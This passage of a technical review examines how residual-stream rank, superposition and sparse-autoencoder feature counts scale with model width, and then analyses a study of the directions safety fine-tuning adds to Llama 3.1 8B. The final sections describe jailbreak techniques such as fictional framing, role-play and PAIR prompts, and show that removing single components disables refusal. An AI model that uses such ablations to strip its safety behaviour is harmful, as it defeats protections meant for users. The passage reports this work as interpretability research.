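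A gap of this kind appears in real models of equal width. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained models with the same shape as the smallest GPT-2 (12 layers, width 768). The participation ratio of the whole residual stream fell to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more at the last layer. Wang and colleagues report an entropy rank of 656 for the middle layer of GPT-2 itself. The models are not identical and the two studies may treat outliers differently, but the widths are the same. A small participation ratio is therefore normal for a residual stream and does not depend on Guda's way of dividing it up.

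Guda's prompts also limit how many directions could appear. The 16 wordings of each question combine four two-way choices, such as whether some irrelevant text comes first. If a model's vector for a prompt were the sum of one part for the question and one part for each choice, all 224 vectors would span at most 17 dimensions after centring, 13 for the questions and 4 for the wording. Real vectors also reflect combinations of question and wording, which would add dimensions, but the number of questions would be the same for a wider model. The threefold rise on the story openings is what one would expect if the prompts, rather than the models, set the limit.

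The small number of samples doesn't seem to explain why the wide models had lower ranks than the narrow ones. With 224 vectors, no measure could give a rank above 223, so Guda's data could never have shown the thousands of directions that Wang and colleagues found. But Guda reasonably argues that the measure was not limited by the sample size, because it moved from 4 to 14 between prompt sets and reached 65 in the remainder. Chun and colleagues' rule for small samples, from the previous section, would raise the remainders of the two widest models from 36 and 43 to about 43 and 52, and those of the two narrowest from 48 and 65 to about 61 and 91. The wide models would still have lower ranks. However, the rule assumes independent samples, and 16 wordings of one question are far from independent.

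Outliers can also distort comparisons between model sizes. In *Variable-Width Transformers*, Wu, Sieberling and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters and a width of 1,600, and computed the entropy of its spectrum from squared singular values. In the middle layers the entropy fell to nearly zero, which corresponds to an effective rank close to 1. A few very large activation vectors can cause this kind of collapse, which Wang and colleagues avoided by leaving such vectors out.

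*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the largest activation increases with the number of parameters within most model families, including Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3. In Gemma 2, however, the 9B model has a lower peak than the 2B model. The largest value was in the residual stream in 22 of the 24 models in the main analysis. If researchers leave such extreme values in their data, a larger model can have a lower effective rank than a smaller one even when the rest of its spectrum is broader.

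All of this evidence best fits the interpretation that added width mostly adds low-variance directions. This explains why entropy rank over singular values grows about as fast as width, why the participation ratio barely moves, and why the two measures diverge in Jha and Reagen's MLPs. For the residual stream, it is still an inference, because none of these studies applied both measures to the residual streams of narrow and wide models on the same text.

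The added directions can matter despite their low variance, as Wang and colleagues' restoration experiment showed. Guda tested importance by scrambling parts of the stream while models wrote. Scrambling the leading block changed the text immediately, and scrambling the intermediate block changed it several tokens later. The models also needed the remainder at every step, although each direction in it has little variance and little direct effect on the next token. An auditor who examined only the few highest-variance directions would therefore miss a larger share of the directions in use in a wider model.

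### Comparisons within one model family

Models from different families differ in data, architecture and training, so the cleanest test would compare many sizes of one family on the same large sample of text, using several measures of the residual stream's rank. We have not found such a test. The closest evidence comes from the Pythia pair, where entropy rank grew about as fast as width, and from Guda's four pairs, where the participation ratio did not.

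In *Diff-eRank*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024) did cover a whole family, Meta's OPT models from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, but they measured the difference in entropy rank between each trained model and an untrained copy with random weights, rather than the trained model's rank alone. They computed both ranks from the final-layer activations of each sentence. On a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, the drop from the untrained to the trained model was 4.6 for the smallest model and 7.3 for the largest. On school science questions, it rose from 1.4 to 3.0, with one small reversal along the way.

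Wei and colleagues interpret the larger drop as a sign that larger models remove more redundant information. The drop does not show whether the rank of the trained models rises or falls with size, since it could be larger only because the untrained models start with a higher rank. If every untrained model starts near the maximum set by the number of tokens in a sentence, the larger models end up with a lower rank per sentence. They could still have a higher rank over a large body of text, because a model could use few directions within any one sentence but different directions for different sentences.

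Intrinsic dimension also shows little sign of growing in proportion to width. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured it at the last token of 20-token sequences from books, web text and Wikipedia, in samples of 10,000. In five models with a width of 4,096, intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 and peaked in the early or middle layers. A smaller and a larger Pythia model had the same kind of peak. Guda also cites a 2023 result on three OPT models, in which intrinsic dimension did not change significantly as width increased from 1,024 to 4,096. These findings agree with Guda's results, but they are weak evidence about linear rank, which can rise while intrinsic dimension stays the same.

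### Training choices change rank too

Developers rarely change only a model's size, and some of the other choices they make affect rank. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models modelled on OLMo, an openly documented family. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters, excluding embeddings, and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens of text. Kulkarni and colleagues studied the unembedding matrix, the final matrix that turns the residual stream into a score for each possible next token. Its effective rank is computed from the model's weights, so it does not depend on any sample of text.

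They computed entropy rank over singular values and found that it depended strongly on two settings. It was higher with larger batches, meaning more text per training step, and lower with weaker weight decay, a pressure that keeps the weights small. The best models often had a high rank, but rank did not reliably predict performance. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same prediction error, rank varied from about 40% to 80% of its maximum. Some high-rank models performed badly, mostly those trained on little text with large batches.

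This complicates comparisons between released models, since a larger model may have a higher-rank unembedding matrix only because it was trained with larger batches. The same settings had little effect on the rank of the last token's final-layer activations, so the problem may be smaller for studies of the residual stream. Other training choices do affect activations, however. When Oskin trained models of GPT-2's size so that every layer could be read as a prediction of the next token, the participation ratio in the part of the network before the answer forms fell from about 25 to 14. Adding a fixed rotation to the stream, together with a training penalty that controls when the answer appears, raised it to about twice the normal value. Model quality stayed within the normal range in both cases, and all the models had a width of 768.

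## Does the number of features grow with model size?

Larger models have room for far more features than smaller ones, but nobody has reliably counted how many they store. Effective rank cannot provide the count because it cannot exceed the model's width, and a model can store more features than that in superposition. A model of width 4,096 could have the same effective rank whether it stored one million features or two million. The available evidence comes from the theory of superposition, which gives limits on storage, and from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), whose latent counts depend heavily on the dictionary size a researcher chooses.

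### Interference falls as width grows

Features in superposition interfere because their directions overlap. The overlap of two vectors of length one is the sum of the products of their coordinates, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are identical. For random directions in d dimensions, the mean squared overlap is 1/d. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along the first axis, the overlap is the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, all have the same average, which must be 1/d. At a width of 4,096, a typical overlap is therefore 1/64, or about 0.016.

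Arranging the directions more carefully could barely lower their mean squared overlap below 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. A bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that the mean for n directions is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). With a million directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is only 0.4% below 1/d.

Suppose a feature is active with strength 1, along with 50 others of the same strength. Projecting the activations onto the feature's direction gives 1 plus the sum of 50 small overlaps, some positive and some negative. Their variances add up to 50/d, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(50/d). This is 0.11 at width d = 4,096 and 0.08 at d = 8,192.

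The noise depends on the number of active features, not the total number the model stores. The total still matters because each inactive feature is another chance for a false reading. The table assumes that a model stores a million inactive features alongside the 50 active ones, that a reading above 0.5 counts as "present", and that the noise follows a normal distribution.

| Width | Standard deviation of the noise | Expected false readings per input |
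|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.16 | 690 |
| 4,096 | 0.11 | 3 |
| 8,192 | 0.08 | 0.00008 |

At width 8,192, the model could store about 40 billion features before it had three false readings per input. But this assumes the number of active features stays at 50. With 100 active at once, the noise would be back to 0.11.

Trained models do not place their features at random. A model can have wider angles between features that would otherwise interfere, or give related features similar directions. For example, "Christmas" and "December" often occur together, so overlap between them can make both easier to read. The calculation shows how interference changes with width, but not how much of it a particular model has.

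### How many features fit

How many features a model can store depends on how reliably it must be able to read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates two claims that researchers often treat as one. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can recover each strength from the activation, which requires a wider activation. If at most k of m features are active at once, a nonlinear method can recover them from an activation whose width is proportional to k log(m/k), but linear probes that work for every combination of active features need a width nearly proportional to k² log m.

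The k² comes from the worst case, in which all the overlaps push a reading in the same direction. Keeping every overlap below ε/k keeps the total error below ε when k features are active. Random directions achieve this once the width is on the order of (k/ε)² log m. Garg and colleagues also prove that no other choice of directions and linear probes can do much better, and that adding a bias and an activation function to the probes does not help much.

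Most inputs are easier than the worst case. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) shows that a width proportional to k log m is enough if the directions are random and the probes only have to work with high probability on a given set of active features. In simulations of many settings, with 40,000 trials each, a normal approximation like the one behind the table above closely matched the failure rate when failures were rare.

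The two guarantees require very different widths. For a million features, 50 of them active at once, and an error below 0.5, the construction in Garg and colleagues' proof needs a width of about 640,000 to succeed with 99% probability. Without other noise, Vompa's formula gives about 7,600, which is within the range of current models. For a billion features, it gives only about 10,400. In both results, the number of features that fit grows exponentially with width, so the number active at once is a much tighter constraint than the number stored.

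Representing a feature is also easier than computing it. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute many yes-or-no features from their inputs. A layer can represent such features using a number of dimensions proportional to the logarithm of the number of features. But under assumptions about depth and parameters, a network of width d can compute only about d²/log d features from some families. If computation is the limit, doubling the width allows a little under four times as many features, which is far from exponential growth.

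### Better performance does not require more features

Larger models predict text better, possibly because they have learned more features. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, show that a model can also improve by storing the same features with less interference. They trained small networks to compress a long list of features, some more common than others, into a narrow layer and then reconstruct the list. They made superposition weak or strong by changing how strongly training shrinks the weights.

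In weak superposition, the network stores the most common features cleanly and leaves out the rest. Its loss (the average reconstruction error) comes from the omitted features, so a wider network has a lower loss because it stores more features. How fast the loss falls with width depends on how common the omitted features are. For example, if the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−1.5), the loss falls as one over the square root of the width.

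In strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. The squared overlaps shrink as 1/width, and so does the loss, for a wide range of feature frequencies. The narrow and wide networks store the same number of features.

Even in strong superposition, the network stores some features better than others. In a network of width d, about d²/2 features had long vectors and small overlaps, if the data contained that many, while rarer features had shorter vectors and larger overlaps. The figure comes from geometry, because at most d(d + 1)/2 directions can all have the same small overlap with one another. Doubling the width would therefore allow four times as many well-stored features, from about 8 million at width 4,096 to 34 million at width 8,192.

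Liu and colleagues then examined language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia families, with up to about 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its row in the final matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap fell roughly as 1/width. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the loss fell as width^(−0.91), close to the predicted exponent of −1.

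This is good evidence that the models use strong superposition for tokens, but it cannot show whether larger models have more features. If tokens are counted as the features, their number is set by the vocabulary and does not grow with width. The number of more abstract features, such as whether a request is harmful, might grow without affecting the overlap between tokens. Part of the loss also comes from processing in the layers, which the toy networks lack. Liu and colleagues suggest that a similar exponent for that part could explain why the total loss falls nearly as 1/width.

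*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) argues that scaling laws are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the superposition hypothesis. Katta compares two models with the same number of parameters but different shapes. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width² × layers, so a model of width 4,096 with 32 layers has about as many as one of width 8,192 with 8 layers. Earlier experiments found that such changes in shape have little effect on performance. If equally good models trained on the same data learn the same features, both models must store the same number of features.

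But the wide model has half as many coordinates in total (65,536 instead of 131,072). If each feature belongs to one layer, each layer of the wide model must hold four times as many features in twice the width. This would require sparser features, but how often a feature occurs depends on the data, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either superposition is an incomplete theory of how models represent features, or the two models learn different features.

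The contradiction arises only if the layers of the narrow model are already full. If they have spare room, the wide model can hold more features per layer and tolerate the extra interference. Dividing the features among the layers is also questionable, since the residual stream carries information from one layer to the next. The argument's stronger point is that performance follows the number of parameters, while storage depends on width. A model could therefore gain features by becoming deeper without increasing the width that limits its effective rank.

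### Neurons that recur in different models

The most direct evidence across model sizes comes from neurons rather than directions in the residual stream. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that behave alike in independently trained models. They ran pairs of similarly sized models on the same 10 million tokens and correlated the activations of each neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart.

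The number of matches rose as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. The models ranged from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that fifty-fold increase in neurons, the exponents imply that the number of matches rose by a factor of 7 to 15, while the share of neurons with a match fell. Untrained networks had few matches and showed no trend with size, so having more neurons to compare does not by itself explain the growth.

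Dravid and colleagues also found that matching neurons respond to a narrower range of inputs in larger models, and more often to specialised material such as code and mathematics. This suggests that single neurons cleanly represent more properties in larger models. The finding doesn't give the total number of features, because most neurons have no match and features in superposition are spread over many neurons. Smaller models could also have represented some of the newly matched properties, mixed in with others.

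### Why latents are not a count of features

SAEs can find features that no single neuron isolates, and larger dictionaries have kept finding more of them. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) traces the growth of these dictionaries from 4,096 features in a 2023 paper to 34 million in its 2024 successor. But researchers set the dictionary's size before training, and a larger dictionary can use all its entries without capturing anything new.

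One reason is feature splitting, in which several latents replace one. A small dictionary might have a single latent for legal text, while a larger one has separate latents for contracts and court rulings. The network may store that distinction, or the SAE may have divided a single feature because this slightly improved its reconstruction.

Feature absorption also distorts the count. Suppose a network stores "animal" and "dog" as separate features, both active in text about dogs. An SAE can use one latent instead of two on such text by adding the animal direction to its dog latent. Its animal latent then does not activate on text about dogs, so neither latent matches a feature of the network.

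The mix of latents also changes with dictionary size and model size. In GPT-2 Small, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) found that the share of latents tied to a single token rose from 0.8% to 1.48% when the dictionary was made eight times as large, so their number grew roughly fifteen-fold. In a comparison of three models, the share fell by about two-thirds for every tenfold increase in the model's parameters. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that dictionaries of equal size sample different kinds of features from small and large models.

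Researchers might still be able to tell when a dictionary is too small. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) considers activations that are exact sums of a few entries from a fixed dictionary, with inputs that cover every combination of features. Any dictionary that is even one entry smaller but still reproduces every activation must use twice as many entries on some input. Real SAEs reproduce activations only approximately, so this doubling may be harder to see.

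Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested whether a feature count can level off as the dictionary grows in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter. They calculate their count by applying the entropy-rank formula to the latents' shares of the total activation, so rare and weak latents add little. The count can exceed the width because it counts latents rather than perpendicular directions.

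Bereska and colleagues trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks. Each task was to report whether the number of ones among four specific bits was odd or even, which limited the number of meaningful features. They then trained SAEs with dictionaries from half to 16 times the size of the hidden layer. With a strong enough penalty on activation, the number of features counted levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept rising, which they attribute to feature splitting. With a very strong penalty, the SAE suppressed the features altogether.

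The number of features may plateau, but the level depends on the analysis settings, and Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing only networks analysed in the same way. The parity networks are also much simpler than a language model. Even with a fixed dictionary, the total varies greatly with the counting method. In one MLP of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents were active, but the entropy-based count was 5,600.

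### Curved features

Some features are manifolds, which are sets of activations that represent a continuous or cyclic quantity along a curve or surface rather than a single direction. The circle of weekdays in the first section is an example. An SAE has to approximate the curve with straight directions, and it can keep improving the approximation by using more latents, each covering a shorter stretch.

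*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model continues text with a fixed line width, it has to predict where each line will break, so it tracks the number of characters in the current line. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten responded to this count. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between 45 and 65, and the latents for higher counts had wider ranges.

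The ten latents are pieces of one curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variance between the averages. Within those dimensions the averages form a twisting curve, which the ten latents together reproduce closely. Replacing only the six-dimensional part of the activation changed where the model broke the line, so the model uses this representation.

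The number of features in this example depends on what counts as a feature. The model represents one quantity, on a curve with an intrinsic dimension of 1, in a six-dimensional subspace, using ten latents. Other dictionaries contained the same family of latents, but some of them split according to the text's line width. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra work of interpreting so many fragments a "complexity tax".

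Tiling curved features with many latents could in principle use up most of a dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models SAE training as a choice of how many latents to assign to each feature. If every feature is a single direction, each needs only one latent, and a dictionary of N latents finds the N most common features. But if a common feature is curved, the SAE may reduce its error more by adding another latent to that feature than by finding a new, rare one.

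Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1 + α)), and the error on a curved feature with n latents falls as n^(−β). The number of features found by a dictionary of N latents then grows in proportion to N if β is larger than α, but only as N^((1 + β)/(1 + α)) if β is smaller. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.05, for example, ten times as many latents would find only about 4.5 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features, and the other 97 million latents all tiled that feature's curve.

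Real SAEs may avoid this outcome. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial surfaces where the feature also varied in strength, as real features do, extra latents stopped helping after about two per dimension. Heavy tiling should also produce many latents with almost parallel directions, but they found few of these in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. They leave the question open because nobody knows the frequencies or shapes of a language model's features.

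Curvature also affects comparisons based on reconstruction error. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski et al., 2026) analysed 844 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. As dictionaries grew, error fell faster in some layers than in others, and measures of the activations' shape, including intrinsic dimension and curvature, helped predict how fast. On 150 artificial surfaces, higher intrinsic dimension slowed the fall in error, and greater curvature left more error at the largest dictionary size. A layer may therefore need a larger dictionary because its activations have a more complicated shape, not because it has more features.

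### Latents that affect the output

Another approach is to count only the latents that affect what the model writes. Sarkar and Deka did this for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using seven SAEs that have 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents and activate about the same number of them per token. On 200 text samples, they estimated each latent's effect by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, then averaging the magnitude of the result. They counted a latent as causal if its average exceeded the cutoff for the top 2% of latents in the smallest SAE, and they used the same cutoff for every SAE.

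The largest dictionary was 64 times the size of the smallest. It had 15.6 times as many active latents (249,566 versus 15,973) but only 4.35 times as many causal ones (1,427 versus 328). Sarkar and Deka conclude that larger dictionaries mostly add latents with little influence on the output.

Splitting could produce part of this gap. If one latent splits into ten that each fire a tenth as often, the average effect of each falls about tenfold. All ten could then miss the threshold, even though together they influence the output as much as the original did. The counts also do not rise steadily from the smallest dictionary to the largest: 328, 240, 171, 532, 488, 763 and 1,427. Sarkar and Deka attribute the early dip to splitting.

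The gap also depends on the threshold. The number of causal latents grew 3.1-fold at three times the original threshold and 4.4-fold at ten times. It grew 12-fold at 0.3 times the threshold and 21-fold at 0.1 times, faster than the number of active latents. The result failed a robustness test that the researchers had set in advance. They argue that the lower thresholds let in noise. However, an appendix reports growth of only 4.0- to 4.7-fold for thresholds down to a quarter of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the 12-fold growth at 0.3.

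The choice of SAEs matters even more. In a set of dictionaries where the number of active latents per token could vary, the causal count rose from 328 to 28,801. That is more than 12 times the model's width of 2,304, so the counted latents cannot all be independent directions. Sarkar and Deka also trained 24 SAEs on artificial data with 50 known causal directions, and no SAE recovered any of them. The method measures which latents have an effect, but it does not give a list of the features the model uses.

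Sarkar and Deka also claim that causal rank, the effective rank of the directions to which the output is sensitive, does not grow with model size. They compare Gemma 2 2B with the 9B model, which has about 3.5 times as many parameters. Both have 328 causal latents because, for this comparison, the paper sets a separate threshold for each model at the top 2% of a 16,384-latent dictionary. Sarkar and Deka acknowledge this and rely instead on the similar distribution of effects in the two models. For example, applying the 9B model's threshold to the 2B model gave 336 causal latents.

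Two models with similar distributions at one dictionary size may still have different causal ranks. Sarkar and Deka estimated the 2B model's causal rank by fitting a curve to the counts from the larger dictionaries and extrapolating to where it levels off, at about 1,990, or 86% of the model's width. They tested the 9B model with only one dictionary, so they could not fit a curve. If its causal rank were also 86% of its width of 3,584, it would be about 3,100. The 95% confidence interval for the 2B estimate runs from 545 to 5,130, which includes both 1,990 and 3,100 and extends well past the maximum possible for that model.

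## What directions does safety fine-tuning add?

Pan and colleagues found that safety fine-tuning added one dominant direction to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that predicts refusal, and several smaller ones that respond to features of particular jailbreaks, such as fictional framing. Their study also contains the conjecture but does not test it, because they measured rank in only one model and did not compare more varied training data with less varied data.

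### Training the model to refuse jailbreaks

The training set had 1,300 harmful and 1,300 harmless prompts. The harmful ones included plain requests and versions that used known jailbreak methods. The harmless ones came from OR-Bench, a collection of innocent questions that resemble harmful ones.

In the supervised run, according to the paper's appendix, the model was trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, not to write refusals. The DPO run paired a refusal with a compliant answer for each prompt, preferring the refusal when the prompt was harmful and the compliant answer when it was harmless. Each run made one pass through the data, or about 110 updates at the stated batch size of 24.

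StrongREJECT is a test that scores the harmfulness of a model's answers from 0 to 1. Training lowered the model's average score over all jailbreaks from 0.65 to 0.05. The trained model also reached 90% accuracy in deciding which prompts to refuse.

### From activations to components

Pan and colleagues derive the safety residual space from a fitted map, Wx + b, that predicts the activation after training from the activation x before it. They apply singular value decomposition to W − I, which splits the change into components. Each component projects x onto one direction (a right singular vector), multiplies the projection by a singular value, and adds the result along another direction (a left singular vector).

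In the first section's toy model, training added the harmfulness coordinate to the refusal coordinate. The right singular vector is therefore the harmfulness direction, which the change depends on, and the left singular vector is the refusal direction, along which the activation moves.

Pan and colleagues study the right singular vectors, which they call components. They label these by layer and order of singular value, so L14-C6 has the sixth-largest singular value at layer 14. They call the first component of each layer dominant and the rest non-dominant. They describe the space as the span of directions that developed during safety training, but a right singular vector can also correspond to a property that the original model already represented and that training connected to something new.

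The paper's effective rank is the smallest number of components that together account for a set share of the summed squared singular values. Pan explains in slides on the paper that a 70% threshold keeps the focus on fewer than ten components.

Pan and colleagues treat a component's share of this total as its share of the shift's variance. That is accurate only if the original activations vary equally in all directions. Suppose W − I has a singular value of 3 along a direction where the activations have variance 1, and a singular value of 1 along a direction where they have variance 100. The first component accounts for 90% of the sum of squared singular values but only 8% of the shift's variance (9 out of 109). Variances in the residual stream are very unequal, so the two shares could differ greatly in practice.

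### What the theorem does and does not show

Pan and colleagues use a theorem to justify treating components as feature directions. They assume that training has converged, so that the average log-probability of the target outputs is within a small margin of the best possible value. They conclude that for every direction in the space, there are two inputs whose activations differ along that direction, and the model is more likely to give the aligned output for one than for the other.

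In their proof, Pan and colleagues suppose that some direction has no such pair of inputs. Removing it would leave the probability of every training output, and therefore the training objective, unchanged. They conclude that a converged model can't contain such a direction.

This last step does not follow. If removing a direction leaves the objective unchanged, the models with and without it are equally good, and training could converge to either. The conclusion would follow only if the objective penalized useless directions, and the stated objective does not. It is also doubtful that about 110 updates are enough for convergence.

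*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning on refusals changes the weights of most layers in many directions, as measured by stable rank. It conjectures that many of these changes are unnecessary and damage the model's reasoning, and proposes restricting training to low-rank updates.

Even a valid proof would not show that the directions are interpretable, because a direction could help meet the training objective by detecting a quirk of the training prompts that people have no name for.

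### Rank by layer

In the supervised run, the rank was 1 at every threshold in the first ten of the model's 32 layers. It then rose to a peak near layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. In the DPO run, the rank kept rising through the last layer. Pan and colleagues suggest that DPO's pairs of answers lead to more varied outputs, though the supervised run's one-word labels could also explain the difference.

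The rank of 1 in the early layers may mean that almost nothing changed there, since even a tiny change has a threshold rank of at least 1. Pan and colleagues similarly interpret these as layers where safety training neither adds nor strengthens directions.

### The dominant component predicts refusal

Pan and colleagues tested what the components encode by using each one as the weights of a linear classifier that predicts whether the model will refuse. The dominant component predicted refusal well from about layer 18. A probe vector, a direction they fitted to examples of refusal and compliance, was already accurate at layer 3. The probe may detect signs of harmfulness that the model has not yet used to decide whether to refuse.

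In later layers, the dominant component did about as well as the probe, although the researchers found it without labels. On StrongREJECT requests, the component was right 94% of the time, compared with 76–79% for two versions of the probe. On prompts from PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, the probes did slightly better, at 90–91% to the component's 88%. The dominant component also affects behaviour. When Pan and colleagues removed L25-C1 from the activations, the fine-tuned model lost its ability to refuse.

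Other components also predicted refusal. In each layer, the best of the first 100 components was nearly as accurate as the probe, yet all 100 were nearly perpendicular to it. Pan and colleagues infer that the probe combines several safety directions. It would have to combine a great many to be nearly perpendicular to each, because an equal mixture of ten perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of 0.32 with each, and an equal mixture of 100 still has 0.1. Alternatively, harmful and harmless prompts may differ in many correlated ways, in which case several perpendicular directions could predict refusal even if the model used only one of them.

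### Tracing components back to words

The components come without labels, so Pan and colleagues had to work out what each one responds to. They adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a number the network has computed among the inputs that produced it. The method works backwards one layer at a time and keeps the total relevance constant. If a value of 6 is the sum of 4 from one input and 2 from another, the first input receives two-thirds of the relevance and the second one-third.

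Their version, partial layer-wise relevance propagation, works as follows.

1. Project the activation onto the chosen component and square the length of the result, which is large when the component is strongly active.
2. Propagate that number back through the layers to the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.
3. Add up the relevance of each embedding's coordinates to get one score per token.

The researchers can also stop the propagation at an earlier layer. They then write that layer's activation as a weighted sum of its leading components plus an error, and divide the relevance among the weights. Averaging the result over the training prompts gives an estimate of how much each earlier component contributes to a later one.

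The table gives the results for four components of layer 14. The tokens come from one handcrafted prompt that combines several jailbreak techniques. The last column gives each component's relevance to L25-C1, the dominant component at layer 25. A negative value means the component works against refusal.

| Component | Most relevant tokens | Interpretation | Relevance to L25-C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
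| L14-C1 | "divisive", "ideologies" | Harmful subject | 0.517 |
| L14-C2 | "Imagine", "fictional", "hypothetical" | Fictional framing | −0.108 |
| L14-C5 | "Chat", "G", "PT" | Role-play | 0.094 |
| L14-C6 | "happy", "help", "Imagine" | Stock phrase of agreement | 0.086 |

The logit lens, an older method, was less informative. It applies the model's final matrix to a direction to find which tokens the direction favours. For L14-C2, these were "safety", "help" and "happy". The method works best for directions that resemble the vectors of particular tokens, and these components may not resemble any.

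Tracing also showed roughly how the components develop. In early layers, a component draws on several components of the layer before. In later layers, each draws mostly on the corresponding component of the layer before. For example, L20-C1 gets most of its relevance from L19-C1. After layer 15, predictions of refusal stop getting more accurate but keep getting more confident.

### Removing one small component

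Relevance scores suggest what a component responds to, but showing what it does requires an intervention. Pan and colleagues intervened on L14-C6, which is active when a prompt combines an imaginary scenario with an instruction to begin the answer by agreeing to help. PAIR prompts often have this form. When they removed L14-C6 during generation, the model stopped refusing PAIR prompts but still refused the other kinds of jailbreak.

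Removing L14-C6 did little damage to the model's general ability. The fine-tuned model's perplexity on ordinary instructions rose from 6.59 to 7.32, compared with 7.10 before fine-tuning.

This is the study's best evidence that a small component can have a specific function. It also means that some learned directions track surface patterns of known jailbreaks rather than harm itself. The study has no comparable test for the fictional-framing and role-play components, whose labels depend on the relevance scores. Removing most of the non-dominant components together reduced refusal, but this cannot show what each one does.

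*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used another method and also found several refusal-related features with different triggers. It compared a base model with its chat version using a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary of features for two models. Some features specific to the chat model responded to requests for harmful instructions, and others to stereotypes or generally sensitive content. One was active after the model had already refused.

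### Limits of the fitted map

The linear map has 4,096 weights and an offset for each of its 4,096 output coordinates, but it is fitted to only 2,600 training prompts, with one activation from each. Infinitely many matrices can therefore reproduce the training activations exactly, even if the true change is nonlinear. Testing whether a linear map describes the change well requires measuring its error on other prompts.

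The definition of the safety residual space does not determine which of these matrices to use, and the choice affects the rank. Choosing the smallest possible W − I would limit the rank to 2,599. Choosing the smallest possible W would make W − I erase the input along about 1,500 directions that the prompts do not cover, giving a threshold rank far above the reported values.

The components also depend on the training set. L14-C6 probably exists because the training data contained PAIR prompts, and a different set of jailbreaks could produce different components. Singular vectors must be perpendicular, so if two features overlap, a component may be a mixture of them. When two singular values are equal, any rotation of the pair fits equally well, so the two components have no unique meaning.

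All the activations come from the first token of the reply. This is a sensible place to look for a decision to refuse, but these activations don't show changes that affect only later tokens, such as learning to stop partway through a harmful answer.

### What the experiments on other models add

The paper's appendix reports results from the same DPO training on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Ministral 8B Instruct. Both became safer in much the same way as Llama 3.1 8B, but were worse at handling jailbreaks they had not seen in training. The 3B model improved faster at first, while Ministral was the slowest to improve and had the most erratic training.

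Pan and colleagues suggest that a smaller model has trouble learning flexible safety rules without also relying on particular attack patterns. But they report only harmfulness scores for these models, not ranks, so the comparison does not show whether the smaller model's shift used fewer directions.

They also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B with 10 to 160 examples of each jailbreak method, keeping the total number of harmful prompts at 1,300. In the supervised runs, the harmfulness score for PAIR fell from 0.74 before training to 0.004 with 20 examples. They again reported harmfulness scores but not the ranks of these versions, which would have given some evidence on whether more jailbreaks in the data add directions.

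### Later measurements of the shift

Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. This difference is broader because it includes the effects of all post-training, not only safety training. Nakamura subtracted one model's activations from the other's instead of fitting a map, using the last token of each of 200 harmful prompts.

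Researchers often make this comparison by giving the tuned model prompts in a chat format and the base model plain text, so the difference includes the effect of the format. Nakamura found that this inflated the rank by a factor of two to four. The table shows the threshold rank at 95% of the variance, averaged over layers.

| Model | Different formats | Same format | Same format, after centring |
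|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 12 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 34 | 17 | 76 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34 | 16 | 80 |

Centring raises the rank because much of the shift is the same for every prompt, and the variation that remains without this shared part is spread over many more directions. Pan and colleagues' offset b also absorbs any change that is the same for all prompts, so the centred column is the closest match to their measure. Their much lower ranks are compatible with the centred ranks, since they used a lower threshold and a narrower kind of training. Formatting is unlikely to have distorted their results, because they compared two chat models.

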